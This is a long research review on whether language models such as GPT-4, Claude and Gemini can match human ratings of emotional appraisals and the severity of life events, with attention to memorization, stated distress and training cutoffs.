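A label such as "divorce" leaves out the circumstances. Psychologists who study emotion often ask people to rate their appraisals of described events instead. Appraisals are a person's evaluations of an event, such as how controllable, unfair or threatening it is, and they shape the emotion the person feels. People might rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that "the event was sudden or abrupt" or "I was able to influence what was going on during the event".

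None of these items measures gravity directly. The closest is about whether the situation took a great deal of energy to deal with, which resembles the readjustment Holmes and Rahe asked about. Results on appraisals therefore apply only partly to gravity judgments.

### Ratings by writers and by readers

The person who lived through an event can rate it, or a reader can guess that person's ratings from a description. People who describe their own experience know things that the description omits. For example, someone who writes only that they failed a driving test may know that a job depended on it. Even an ideal reader would guess some of the ratings wrong, so the noise ceiling for a model that sees only the text is well below 1.

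Enrica Troiano and two colleagues published a dataset called crowd-enVENT in 2023. Online workers wrote 6,600 descriptions of events that had caused an emotion, about 20 words long on average, and rated them on 21 appraisals. Five readers then rated each of 1,200 of these descriptions, with the words for the writer's emotion blanked out.

### GPT-4 as a reader

Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, gave GPT-4 the same 1,200 descriptions with the same words blanked out. They compared its ratings with the writers' by root mean square error, which penalizes large errors more than mean absolute error does.

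| Rater | Error against the writers |
|---|---|
| One human reader | 1.57 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 1.45 |
| GPT-4, one answer, with an added question about confidence | 1.61 |
| GPT-4, most common of five such answers | 1.12 |
| Most common answer of five readers | 0.99 |

When GPT-4 and a human reader each gave one answer, GPT-4's was closer to the writers' on all 21 appraisals. An error of 1.45 is still large on a five-point scale, since always answering 3 would give an error of √2, or about 1.41, if the writers had used all five answers equally often.

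Combining five answers put people ahead. That is plausible, because five people make different mistakes while five answers from one model mostly repeat the same ones. But the model's gain looks too large for the same reason. When Ruder and colleagues ran GPT-4 repeatedly on 108 of the descriptions, two runs typically differed by 0.61. If the five answers here were as consistent, averaging them would have reduced the error only to

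√[1.61² − 0.61² × 4/10] = 1.56

Voting differs slightly from averaging, but it shouldn't do much better. On pleasantness, where two runs differed by only 0.38, the reported error fell from 1.15 to 0.59. Perhaps the lower figures are mean absolute errors, which never exceed root mean square errors, although Ruder and colleagues label all the figures the same way. The claim that voting improved accuracy by 30 percent therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

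### Constructed stories and real events

An earlier study, *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024), compared two kinds of text. It began with 200 stories that Skerry and Saxe had written for a 2015 brain study. Each story is about 50 words long and was written to evoke one of 20 emotions without mentioning how the character reacts. In one, a student does badly on a quiz because her section leader forgot to assign the readings, and he refuses to raise her grade.

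GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.95 for pleasantness, 0.89 for pressure and 0.84 for long-term consequences. The correlation was only 0.53 for whether the character's emotion was based on something that had already happened, and people seem to have disagreed a good deal on that question. A weaker match on such a question is some evidence against recall of published ratings, as with the ambiguous word scales that Kello and colleagues used.

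Tak and Gratch also trained a classifier to identify the intended emotion from ten appraisals. It was right 94.5 percent of the time with GPT-4's ratings and 45.8 percent with people's. But GPT-4 had rated every story eight times with its randomness set to zero, so each story had several nearly identical sets of ratings. If some of these were in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier could have succeeded by recognizing the story. Tak and Gratch don't say whether they prevented this.

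Next they used crowd-enVENT and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The averages in the last row are calculated from their results.

| Appraisal | Writer and average reader | Writer and GPT-4 | Average reader and GPT-4 | Among readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasantness | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Effort | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
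| Urgency | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Acceptance of the consequences | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| All 21 appraisals | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

GPT-4's ratings agreed better with the average reader's than with the writer's on 20 of the 21 appraisals. Tak and Gratch conclude that the model's ratings reflect the perspective of an average observer rather than that of the person concerned.

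The comparison favors the readers, though, because it sets an average of five people against a single writer, and averaging removes noise. If alpha behaves roughly like a correlation, and two readers agree at r, then agreement with the average of five is higher than agreement with one reader by a factor of

√[5 / (1 + 4r)]

Dividing by this factor for each appraisal puts GPT-4's agreement with a single reader at about 0.48 on average, compared with 0.46 for the writer. So GPT-4 matches the readers' average better than it matches the writer, but mostly because an average is easier to match.

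### Whether GPT-4 could have memorized the ratings

The crowd-enVENT descriptions and ratings were published in 2023 and are free to download. The GPT-4 version that Trott tested on word norms had a stated training cutoff of September 2021. If that cutoff also holds for the June 2023 version that Ruder and colleagues used, its training data predate crowd-enVENT. Tak and Gratch don't say which version they used. Their 200 stories are a greater concern because they date from 2015 and the ratings may have been online for years. Neither study reports checking for memorized material.

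Even so, some results make it unlikely that GPT-4 recalled all the ratings. Its error was 1.45, while reproducing the writers' ratings would have given an error of zero. The average reader, who had only the text, agreed with the writers slightly better than GPT-4 did. The writers also named their emotions, and when Ruder and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the emotion from a list of 13, it was right only about 55 percent of the time.

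Partial recall is harder to exclude. If a model remembered the writers' ratings for 15 percent of the descriptions and otherwise did no better than one human reader, its error would be 1.57 × √0.85, or 1.45, which is GPT-4's score. Such partial recall could therefore account for GPT-4's whole lead over a reader. The lead could also arise without memorization, because a model's answers may contain less personal noise than one reader's.

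As with word norms, a model is less likely to have memorized these ratings than the Holmes-Rahe table, which is short and widely copied. The writers gave 25,200 ratings across the 1,200 descriptions, and a model's training data probably includes only a few copies of the single file that contains them.

A dataset's large size does not rule out memorization, as GPT-4's recall of the Titanic table showed. A distinctive description may also cue recall better than a word like "divorce", because the description appears with only one set of ratings.

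### New events and new ratings

Ratings newer than the model avoid most of this uncertainty. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in Britain and the United States, who rated their own events on 22 appraisal items. Five readers then rated each of 500 accounts. The paper appeared in May 2026, after the models it tests were released, so the ratings were probably not in their training data. However, Sun and colleagues do not say when they collected the data, and they report no check for contamination.

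The errors here are rescaled, so they are not directly comparable with those from crowd-enVENT. Human readers had an average error of 0.389 against the writers' ratings, compared with 0.365 for GPT-5.2 and 0.357 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude was closer to the writers than the readers were on 20 of the 22 items. PsyLLM, a small open model that other researchers had trained on artificial counselling dialogues, had the lowest error, at 0.349. Three other open models did worse than the readers.

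Relative errors can be compared across the two datasets because rescaling doesn't affect them. On the new accounts, GPT-5.2's error was 6 percent below a human reader's and Claude's was 8 percent below. On the public crowd-enVENT descriptions, GPT-4's was also 8 percent below. The models' lead over a reader was about the same on the new ratings as on the public ones, which suggests that recall had not lowered GPT-4's error much. The comparison is rough, since the models, texts and items all differ. Newer models might also be expected to have a larger lead than GPT-4, and if so, recall could have made GPT-4's performance look better than it was.

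Another of Sun and colleagues' experiments works like rewording a story to change its meaning. Writers and readers had explained in their own words how they saw each event, for instance whether the writer had been in control. Where the two disagreed about an appraisal, the researchers gave a model the story with the writer's explanation and then with the reader's. The ratings of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 9B mostly moved in the same direction as the human ratings, which a single stored rating for each story would not explain.

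*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) uses invented events. The researchers based some scenarios on examples in a 1985 study, had GPT-4o add more, and kept 270 after people checked and edited them. Then 72 Americans imagined themselves in a sample of the scenarios and rated each on 17 appraisals. The researchers have since extended the study to models from 2026. They have not yet released the full human ratings, so a model is very unlikely to have memorized them.

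The main results concern the overall pattern of the ratings rather than how closely individual ratings match. People and models arranged the emotions in broadly similar ways, but the eight models rated different events involving the same emotion more uniformly. A classifier identifying the emotion from the ratings had an F1 of 0.63 to 0.80 with the models' ratings and 0.26 with people's. Some of that gap could be noise, because each human average comes from fewer than four people and has a reliability of only 0.44, but the researchers report that the differences remain after they account for sampling noise.

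The low reliability also puts the noise ceiling for single scenarios at about √0.44, or 0.66. A correlation of 0.60 with these averages would therefore be very good for a model, though it would be poor on the Holmes-Rahe table.

The prompts named the emotion ("and you felt" guilt, for example), so a model could have reproduced the textbook pattern for guilt regardless of the event. New scenarios wouldn't prevent this kind of recall. When the researchers left the emotion out, the models' ratings became less uniform but stayed more uniform than people's. A model with this tendency might also rate all bereavements much alike, and a list with one line for the death of a spouse would not reveal this.

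Other studies compare models with theory instead of new human ratings. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) built scenarios in which people choose whether to cooperate, and checked whether models linked each emotion to the appraisals that theory predicts. Llama 3's ratings of who was responsible did not differ significantly between emotions. Success on such a test is weaker evidence of judgment than agreement with new raters, because a model could have learned the theory from textbooks.

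Using a published questionnaire doesn't guarantee that a model's answers will closely match people's either. In 2023, Yongsatianchot and colleagues gave language models the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire. According to the abstract of *Investigating Large Language Models’ Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory*, as carried by Northeastern Global News, the models' answers resembled people's in how appraisals and coping changed over time, but didn't differ along key appraisal dimensions in the way that theory and human data predicted.

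### Why longer descriptions help

Ruder and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and human readers made smaller errors on longer descriptions, with errors levelling off at around 400 to 500 characters. The rank correlation between length and error was −0.79 for GPT-4 and −0.75 for the readers. These correlations appear to be based on ten groups of texts, not individual texts. The shortest group, with under 100 characters, contains about 800 of the 1,200 descriptions, leaving only about 400 across the other nine.

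A longer text gives a rater more information about the event. It may also contain more statements of what the writer felt, which the rater can turn into a rating without weighing the event itself. Blanking out the emotion's name doesn't prevent this, because the writer may still mention crying all night.

Recall could also contribute, since a longer text is a more distinctive cue. But the readers, who had no ratings to remember, improved in nearly the same way. GPT-4's error fell somewhat more steeply than theirs, so recall may have had a small effect.

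The individual appraisals help separate judging from copying. Length mattered most for pleasantness and unpleasantness, which a stated feeling would reveal almost directly, but it also mattered a great deal for suddenness and for who was responsible. A writer who says they cried all night hasn't said whose fault it was, so the extra facts are the better explanation for those appraisals. Tak and Gratch's constructed stories also support this explanation, because GPT-4 agreed closely with people about them even though the stories never mention the character's reaction.

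Sun and colleagues' accounts are longer, at about 95 tokens, but they are poorly suited to settling the question because the researchers asked every writer how the situation made them feel. In one account, a friend's mother has died at 96 after a long illness, and the writer reports feeling "OK". Asked to answer on the writer's behalf how the event had helped or hurt them, a human reader said it hurt because someone they knew had died. Claude said it hadn't really hurt, which was also the writer's answer. Claude may have considered that the mother was old and her death expected, or it may have relied on the "OK".

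Adding the writers' own explanations reduced Claude's error by 0.019 and GPT-5.2's by 0.022, but adding explanations the models had generated increased the errors by 0.017 and 0.011. Extra text therefore doesn't help by itself. The generated explanations added no new facts and often exaggerated the emotion. The writers' explanations did add new information, but some of it was close to the answer, such as a statement that the writer had not felt in control.

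Copying is a bigger concern for gravity than for most appraisals because a sentence about how devastated someone was nearly reveals the rating. A researcher could test for copying by removing such sentences from long accounts, leaving the events and circumstances in place, and having new readers and the model rate both versions. If the removal reduced the model's agreement with the readers much more than the readers' agreement with one another, the model had been relying on the stated feelings.

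## Severity ratings of private interviews

Researchers who interview people about upheavals in their lives usually promise confidentiality, so they publish averages and correlations but not the transcripts or the rating of each transcript. Private interviews can therefore supply held-out ratings. They also describe far more of the circumstances than a checklist label or the short public descriptions that GPT-4 rated for appraisals.

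Interviews with the right ratings are hard to find. Language models have rated interviews for distress, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and depression, but apparently never with the method psychologists designed to rate the gravity of events.

### How the interview method rates an event

*Stressful Life Events and Reward Processing in Adults* (Min, Mazurka and colleagues, 2024) used the Life Events and Difficulties Schedule of Brown and Harris with 107 adults, some of them depressed. An interviewer asked each person about events in areas such as health, housing, money, work, relationships and crime, but did not ask how the person saw them. Research assistants wrote up each recording as short vignettes and deleted any mention of the person's reactions.

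A team of two to four assistants then rated each vignette without knowing whether the person was depressed. They followed a manual with detailed rules and more than 5,000 example events, and chose one of five severity levels: marked, high moderate, low moderate, some, and little or none. They discussed disagreements and settled on a single rating.

Deleting the reactions matters because depressed people may describe the same event as worse than others would. If the raters saw those descriptions, the study could find a link between grave events and depression that came only from how depressed people described their events.

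Before discussion, pairs of raters agreed on severity with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.78. A model that reached about 0.76 against a single rater would agree with the raters as well as they agree with one another. The ceiling against the final rating should be higher, because that rating pools several opinions. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation and the final rating is about as reliable as an average of three raters, its reliability is

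3 × 0.76 / (1 + 2 × 0.76) = 0.90

and the noise ceiling is the square root of that, 0.95.

Some studies report much closer agreement. In *Longitudinal development of the anterior insula-nucleus accumbens white matter pathway through adolescence*, a brain-imaging study, three or four blind coders rated childhood events with an intraclass correlation of 0.99. This statistic is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. It can describe the reliability of one rater or of several raters' average. These can differ a lot, so a high figure may be a poor guide to how reliable any one rater is.

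The main drawback of the schedule is the time it takes. *Acquisition of Rater Agreement for the Stressful Life Events Schedule* reports that the interview, write-up and rating took more than 30 hours in some cases, after eight days of initial training. A model that could do the rating would save some of that time, but it would still need a good interview.

### Gemini's ratings of veterans' interviews

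In *Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures of Veteran Transition Stress*, Bonanno and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate interviews with 106 American veterans about their return to civilian life. The interviews date from 2021 to 2023. The model is very unlikely to have trained on the transcripts or ratings, because they are not public. Qualified researchers can request versions without identifying details.

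Each veteran spoke for a few minutes about what had been difficult and rewarding in the transition. Ten experts met repeatedly to agree on a definition and a scale, then independently rated 20 of the transcripts from 1 (minimal distress) to 5 (high distress). Gemini was told in one line that it was a rater of veterans' stress, and was given the same definition and scale but no examples. Its randomness was set to zero, and it had to explain each rating.

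Gemini's ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.955, with a mean absolute error of 0.49 points. Pairs of experts correlated with each other at 0.83 on average, so one expert should correlate with the average of the other nine at about

0.83 × √[9 / (1 + 8 × 0.83)] = 0.90

By that standard, Gemini did about as well as the average of two or three experts. But with only 20 transcripts, the 95 percent interval for its correlation runs from 0.89 to 0.98, so Gemini may have been no better than a single expert.

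Giving Gemini one rated example made little difference to its performance (the correlation was 0.963), and giving it five seemed to hurt (0.914). However, the researchers removed the example transcripts from the test each time, which left only 15 transcripts in the five-example test.

Gemini then rated all 106 transcripts, and Bonanno and colleagues compared its ratings with the veterans' own answers.

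| What the veterans reported | Correlation with Gemini's rating | Correlation with the veteran's own rating of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the transition | 0.70 | – |
| PTSD symptoms | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Depression | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Loneliness | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Problems with reintegration | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Gemini's ratings were about as closely related to the questionnaires as the veterans' own ratings of difficulty were. This is good evidence that Gemini's ratings reflect something real about the speakers. It is weaker evidence that they reflect the gravity of the events, because the questionnaires measure how people feel and cope, not how serious the events were.

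### Ratings of PTSD and depression

Two other studies from 2026 tested models on symptoms. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 1,437 people who had responded to the attack on the World Trade Center. The responders spoke alone in a private room, for 7.5 minutes on average, about their past, present and future and the effects of the attack. They also filled in a 17-item checklist of PTSD symptoms. The researchers do not publish the recordings or scores, so these too are suitable held-out material.

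Eleven models estimated each person's checklist score from the transcript. Combining GPT-5 with a smaller model trained on such scores gave the best result on the full sample, a correlation of 0.57. Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 187 of the transcripts and reached a correlation of 0.44. On the same 187 transcripts, GPT-5 alone reached 0.59.

The students agreed almost perfectly on how ill the speakers sounded (their intraclass correlation was 0.96), but the speakers' own answers were often different. Correcting for the students' slight disagreement would raise their correlation with the checklist scores only from 0.44 to about 0.45. Many responders probably had symptoms that they never mentioned in the recording. High agreement between raters therefore shows only how closely a model could match those raters, and a model that matched both students perfectly would still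 have missed most of the variation in the checklist scores.

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) gives a reason to distrust a good result from a single prompt. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters. Each rated the same 189 interviews, and Lin compared the ratings with an eight-item depression questionnaire that the speakers had completed.

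In the main analysis, the choice of model accounted for 30.0 percent of the variation in scores, and stable differences between the speakers accounted for 10.5 percent. The speakers' share rises to 31 percent if it includes every component that involved them, such as one model rating a particular speaker as more depressed than another model did.

Lin also looked at the raters that ordered people fairly well, with at least a 70 percent chance of scoring a randomly chosen person who screened positive for depression above one who didn't. Two such raters disagreed on whether to flag a person in 40 percent of cases. They disagreed mostly because some raters gave everyone higher scores than other raters did. When each rater had to flag the same number of people, the disagreement fell to 18 percent.

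Merely reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people a model flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. The Life Events and Difficulties Schedule numbers its levels from 1 for marked severity to 5 for little or none, the opposite of most rating scales, so a model might well make similar mistakes with it. Testing both directions would be sensible.

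Differences between transcripts accounted for about 82 percent of the variation in individual ratings by the experts who rated the veterans, but only about 11 percent for a single configuration in Lin's study. This comparison exaggerates the gap between people and models, because the experts had agreed on a scale beforehand, while several of Lin's models were very small and none had more than 21 billion parameters. No clinicians rated the same interviews as the models. Current leading models may be much more consistent, but a study of gravity should still try several models and prompts before treating one correlation as typical.

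### What private transcripts rule out

Recall of individual ratings is an implausible explanation for the results on the veterans and the World Trade Center responders. Some veterans joined the study through Reddit and might have told similar stories there, but those posts would not have included the experts' ratings of their interviews.

Lin's interviews are less private. They come from two collections that other researchers can license, with the questionnaire scores included, so copies may have reached some models' training data. The results are still evidence against recall, because models that remembered the same published score should agree about the person, and none of the 189 people received the same verdict from all 880 raters. One person had mild symptoms and was below the threshold for screening positive, but half of the raters placed that person above it.

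However, a model could still use a memorized table to rate private texts. Even if nobody has published a rating of a particular divorce, the model might start from the 73 that Holmes and Rahe gave to divorce in general, and adjust it little or not at all.

Data from the Stressful Life Events Schedule, a shorter interview method, suggest how accurate a model could be using this shortcut. *Acquisition of Rater Agreement for the Stressful Life Events Schedule* gives the average threat rating and its standard deviation for categories such as deaths, housing and work. For eight categories with 1,358 events, these figures give a variance of 0.042 between categories and 0.321 within them, so the category explains about 12 percent of the variation. A rater who gave every event the average for its category would correlate with the individual ratings at only 0.34.

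This is a rough recitation baseline for interviews. A more detailed table would do better, because the schedule has 77 items and a category such as deaths covers very different losses. Some of the variation within categories is also noise. The events came from adolescents, about half of them psychiatric inpatients, so the figure for adults may differ. Even so, a model that agreed with raters at 0.80 would almost certainly be using details of the individual case.

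A direct check would measure agreement separately within each kind of event. Among divorces alone, for instance, knowing the usual severity rating for divorce would not help a model tell which divorces were more severe.

### Distress that the speaker states

A model might wrongly base its rating on a feeling the interviewee states, such as that losing a job was unbearable, instead of on the event. The same could happen with the longer public accounts of emotional events.

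The study of veterans can't show whether Gemini relied on the events or on how the veterans said they felt, because it asked for ratings of distress. The interviewers invited the veterans to describe their general feelings, and Gemini and the experts worked from a definition that referred to psychological and emotional strain. One woman, whom Gemini gave the top rating of 5, began, "It's been pretty horrible," and went on to describe sexual trauma in the military and her commander's part in covering it up. Either her opening words or the events could explain the rating. The experts read the same kind of statement in the transcripts they rated, so their agreement with Gemini doesn't settle the question.

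Bonanno and colleagues checked whether Gemini was responding to superficial features of the text. Its ratings were not significantly related to sentence length, word length or variety of vocabulary, but they correlated modestly (0.32) with the number of words. These checks make it unlikely that Gemini gave higher ratings merely for elaborate language, but none measures how often the veterans named a feeling.

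The study also illustrates how a person's distress can differ from the gravity of what happened to them. Veterans with low ratings had often been through significant trauma but described it as something they had dealt with, while those with high ratings tended to describe themselves as stuck. Gemini itself produced this comparison, and the researchers recommend that people check it. If it is right, two veterans who lost a comrade in similar circumstances could get very different ratings. That is appropriate for a measure of distress, but raters using the Life Events and Difficulties Schedule should give both losses the same severity.

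Kaliosis and colleagues had three graduate students check 359 claims in the explanations Llama 3.1 70B gave for its ratings. By majority vote, the students judged that 88.9 percent of the claims repeated something the speaker had directly mentioned and 6.4 percent were inferences from what the speaker had said. This is consistent with a model that bases its ratings on reported symptoms, but a directly mentioned fact can also be an event or a circumstance, and a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its rating.

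GPT-5's estimates were at least partly specific to PTSD, since they had almost no correlation with alcohol problems (0.005). In a subset of 705 people, model estimates still correlated with PTSD scores after the researchers controlled for general negative emotion (partial correlation 0.55), so the models were probably not just responding to an unhappy tone. They could still have relied on PTSD symptoms that the speakers named, such as nightmares. That is a legitimate way to estimate a symptom score, but not to rate how grave an event was.

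*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk for Schizophrenia* (2025) offers more suggestive evidence. Its model was more accurate at predicting symptoms that patients report than symptoms that a clinician has to observe. This would fit with models relying on what speakers say about their own condition. A simpler explanation is that transcripts leave out posture, movement and facial expression, so the model lacked evidence for many of the observed symptoms. The model also underestimated anxiety and depression, which patients can describe, so it wasn't copying their statements perfectly.

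The choice of interview can make copying easier. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) contrasts two interviews with college students. One resembles a first appointment and covers the student's life broadly. The other asks ten questions taken from the diagnostic criteria for depression, about symptoms such as changes in sleep, appetite and energy, and each symptom counts as present or absent. A model that reads the second interview could come close to the depression score by counting the symptoms that the student confirmed. The equivalent for life events would be a model that predicts a stress rating from an interview that asks how stressful the event was.

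### Giving a model the vignettes

Vignettes from the Life Events and Difficulties Schedule would largely close this gap, because their writers have already removed the interviewees' reactions. Searches in October 2026 found no published study that had given such vignettes to a language model.

In an invented example, two men are made redundant. One has savings and another job waiting, but tells the interviewer that he is devastated. The other has three children and overdue rent, but says he is fine. Raters who follow the manual should rate the second man's loss as more severe. A model that relied on stated distress would rate the first man's loss as more severe when given the full transcripts, and could not reliably separate the two when given the vignettes, which omit stated distress. A model that rated job loss by its usual weight would give both men the same rating in either condition,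 while a model that judged the circumstances would rate the second man's loss higher in both.

Researchers with existing interviews could run this comparison on a few hundred events. They would give the model the transcript, the vignette and the bare label in separate requests, and score each set of ratings against the consensus of the blind raters. If the model agreed well with the raters on the vignettes, and much better than on the labels, that would be the most direct evidence yet that a model can judge gravity. With 200 vignettes from different people, a correlation of 0.80 would have a 95 percent interval from about 0.74 to 0.85, well above the category baseline of 0.34.

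The manual complicates the test a little because human raters look up similar cases among its examples. A fair comparison would give the model the same rules and examples. A model that had seen the manual in training might do well without being given it, at least on vignettes that resemble an example. That would be a useful kind of recall, since raters are supposed to apply the examples to new cases. Researchers could measure this effect by separately scoring vignettes with no close match in the manual.

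*Researcher-Rated "Snapshots" of Stress* (Cole, Corneau and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper alternative to the full interview. In the study, 378 adults described how the Covid pandemic had changed 11 areas of their lives, using about three factual sentences per area and leaving out how they felt. Two researchers who didn't know the participants' own ratings scored the descriptions from −4 (most negative impact) to +4 (most positive). Intraclass correlations between the raters were 0.91 to 0.97. The study did not use AI, but its descriptions would work well for testing a model, provided that they have stayed private.

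The participants had also rated the impact on the same scale, so a model's rating of each text can be compared with both theirs and the researchers'. A model that judges circumstances should agree more closely with the researchers, who saw only the facts, than with the participants. Part of that difference would come from noise in the participants' single ratings, and how closely the researchers and participants agreed would show how large a difference to expect.

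The method may work partly because it asks about specific areas of life, not only because it leaves out feelings. The researchers' ratings were less closely related to neuroticism, a tendency toward negative emotions, than a standard stress questionnaire was. But so were the participants' own ratings, which did include feelings. A drawback of the short format was that at least one rater marked about 20 percent of the responses as having too little content. Only 1.3 percent contained too much emotion.

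With either method, vignettes can still contain clues to a person's reaction after editing. A vignette might say that someone took six weeks off work after a burglary, which is a fact about the aftermath and also a sign of distress. Human raters see the same clue, so their agreement with a model would not show whether the clue influenced the ratings. Rating a sample of vignettes with and without such facts would help measure that influence.

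Privacy also limits which models researchers can test. The licences for Lin's interviews required local processing, which ruled out the strongest commercial models. Bonanno and colleagues sent their transcripts to Google's servers, including some with the experts' ratings attached as examples. They recommend that clinics use contracts that forbid the provider from training on patients' transcripts. Researchers who want to reuse their interviews as held-out material need the same protection.

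## Results predicted before they were published

Private ratings stay out of a model's training data only until someone publishes them. Ratings published after the model's training cutoff can also serve as held-out norms, and unlike private transcripts, they let anyone repeat the test.

The control depends on when the training text ends and when the ratings first appeared, and both dates are harder to establish than they seem.

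### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check the training cutoff they state. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, a 2026 paper about an AI system that solved the theory problems of a physics olympiad, adds that a cutoff usually describes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further on smaller collections, which may be newer, and they often build several releases on the same first stage. On this view, test material published after the stated cutoff but before the model's release may still have been in its training data.

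In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated models' training cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, such as when an actor died. They graded the answers from 0 to 2 and looked for dates at which the scores dropped sharply.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | When scores dropped | Cutoff the model gave when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
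| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | November 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 | – |

Asking a model for its cutoff is clearly a poor way to find it. The developers' dates look more reliable, and most of their errors are on the safe side, because a model with little information about the months before its stated cutoff is unlikely to have much about the months after. Grok-4 is a slight exception because its second drop came some weeks after the stated date.

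However, the method can't show that a particular document was absent from the training data. Ten news outlets on average had covered each story in the test, but a table of ratings might appear in only one journal article. That table could have been in the training data without affecting the scores, or could have been missing from a period that the data otherwise covered well.

A model can also predict an old version of a text better than the current one. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles and measured which version each model predicted best. The RedPajama models were trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia but best predicted versions from 2019. Collections of web pages contain many old copies of the same text, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. A model trained on new life-event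 ratings may likewise still give the 1967 weights, because those appeared far more often in its training data.

Leaving a website out of the training data doesn't necessarily remove its content either. FalconRW, one of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, was trained without pages from Wikipedia's own site, but it learned Wikipedia text that other sites had copied.

The date of the ratings needs the same care. Researchers often post a preprint or deposit their data months before a journal publishes the paper, and results may also appear in a thesis or a conference talk, so the relevant date is the earliest of these.

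A model that can search the web has no effective cutoff, because it can look the ratings up during the test. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, published in 2026, used a version of GPT-4o mini without web access, so answers could have leaked only through training. To check for such a leak, the researchers compared asking the model directly about published papers' citations with asking it about ten qualities of each paper, such as how well it was written. The direct question worked less well, but it should have worked at least as well if the model had remembered the citation counts.

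*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives three options for researchers who need firmer assurance: training their own model, using one whose training data is public, or using only situations they can verify are newer than the cutoff.

### GPT-4's predictions for 70 experiments

The best-known study to use unseen results is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024). They gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. A treatment effect is how much a change in the material shifts people's average answer, such as how much a message about flooding raises support for a climate policy.

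Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the experimental material and had it simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans. Its prediction was the difference between its average answers with and without the treatment. Across all the experiments, the predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, which was as accurate as human forecasters or more so. They report a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the training data.

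GPT-4 was slightly more accurate on the unpublished experiments than on the published ones. If it had depended on remembered results, it should have been less accurate on the unpublished ones. This is good evidence that the model could predict results it had never read. It is weaker evidence that recall did not help with the published experiments, because the two groups contain different experiments. If the published ones were harder to predict, recall could have partly offset that difficulty.

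The final version of the study appeared in *Nature* only in July 2026. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that this version covers more than 119,000 people, and that GPT-4 and human forecasters both overestimated effect sizes about twofold. GPT-4 was also much less accurate on a separate group of 15 large studies with field experiments.

### Why an effect is easier to predict than a rating

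A treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so an error that affects both averages equally disappears. Write T and C for people's average answers with and without the treatment, and suppose that a model's answers are always b points too high. Its predicted effect is

(T + b) − (C + b) = T − C

which is exactly right. A gravity judgment has no such protection. In Kloidt's study, Llama rated everyday situations about two points too threatening on a ten-point scale. A test of how much the threat changed between two versions of a situation would have missed that error.

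GPT-4's twofold exaggeration of effects also doesn't lower the correlation. When effects run in both directions, much of a forecaster's correlation can come from predicting the directions correctly, as much of the models' correlation in the moral experiments came from telling good acts from bad.

Models are also less likely to recall treatment effects than the Holmes-Rahe weights, because few people copy lists of treatment effects. GPT-4's success without recall is therefore little evidence about whether a model recalls the Holmes-Rahe weights. The finding applies best to pairs of events that differ in one circumstance, such as the death of a spouse with and without a prior twenty-year separation, because the difference between their ratings is a kind of treatment effect.

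### New answers to old questions

Researchers have since tested models on other new results, but some of these came from questions that had been asked before. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) tested GPT-4 on the 2021 answers to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families for decades. Those answers came out in October 2024, well after GPT-4's stated cutoff of April 2023, so GPT-4 could not have memorized them. But it could have learned from earlier rounds how people tend to answer such questions.

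The 2021 life-event ratings have the same limitation. A model that finished training before they were published could still have recalled the 1967 weights, which correlate with them at 0.89. To rule out recall, a test needs new ratings of events that earlier tables don't include.

TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a questionnaire study from Jerusalem that used new questions. Rotem Monsa and two colleagues had GPT-4 write personality questions, some based on a psychiatric manual and some on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 estimated the average answer to each question on a five-point scale before 600 people answered them. Its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones.

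These correlations can't come from memorized averages, because no averages existed when GPT-4 made its estimates. But general opinion could account for much of them, since people readily agree with flattering statements about themselves and reject unflattering ones. GPT-4 also wrote the questions, so their wording may have made the answers easier for it to predict. Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, the researchers apparently had no matching set of published questions to show how much recall adds.

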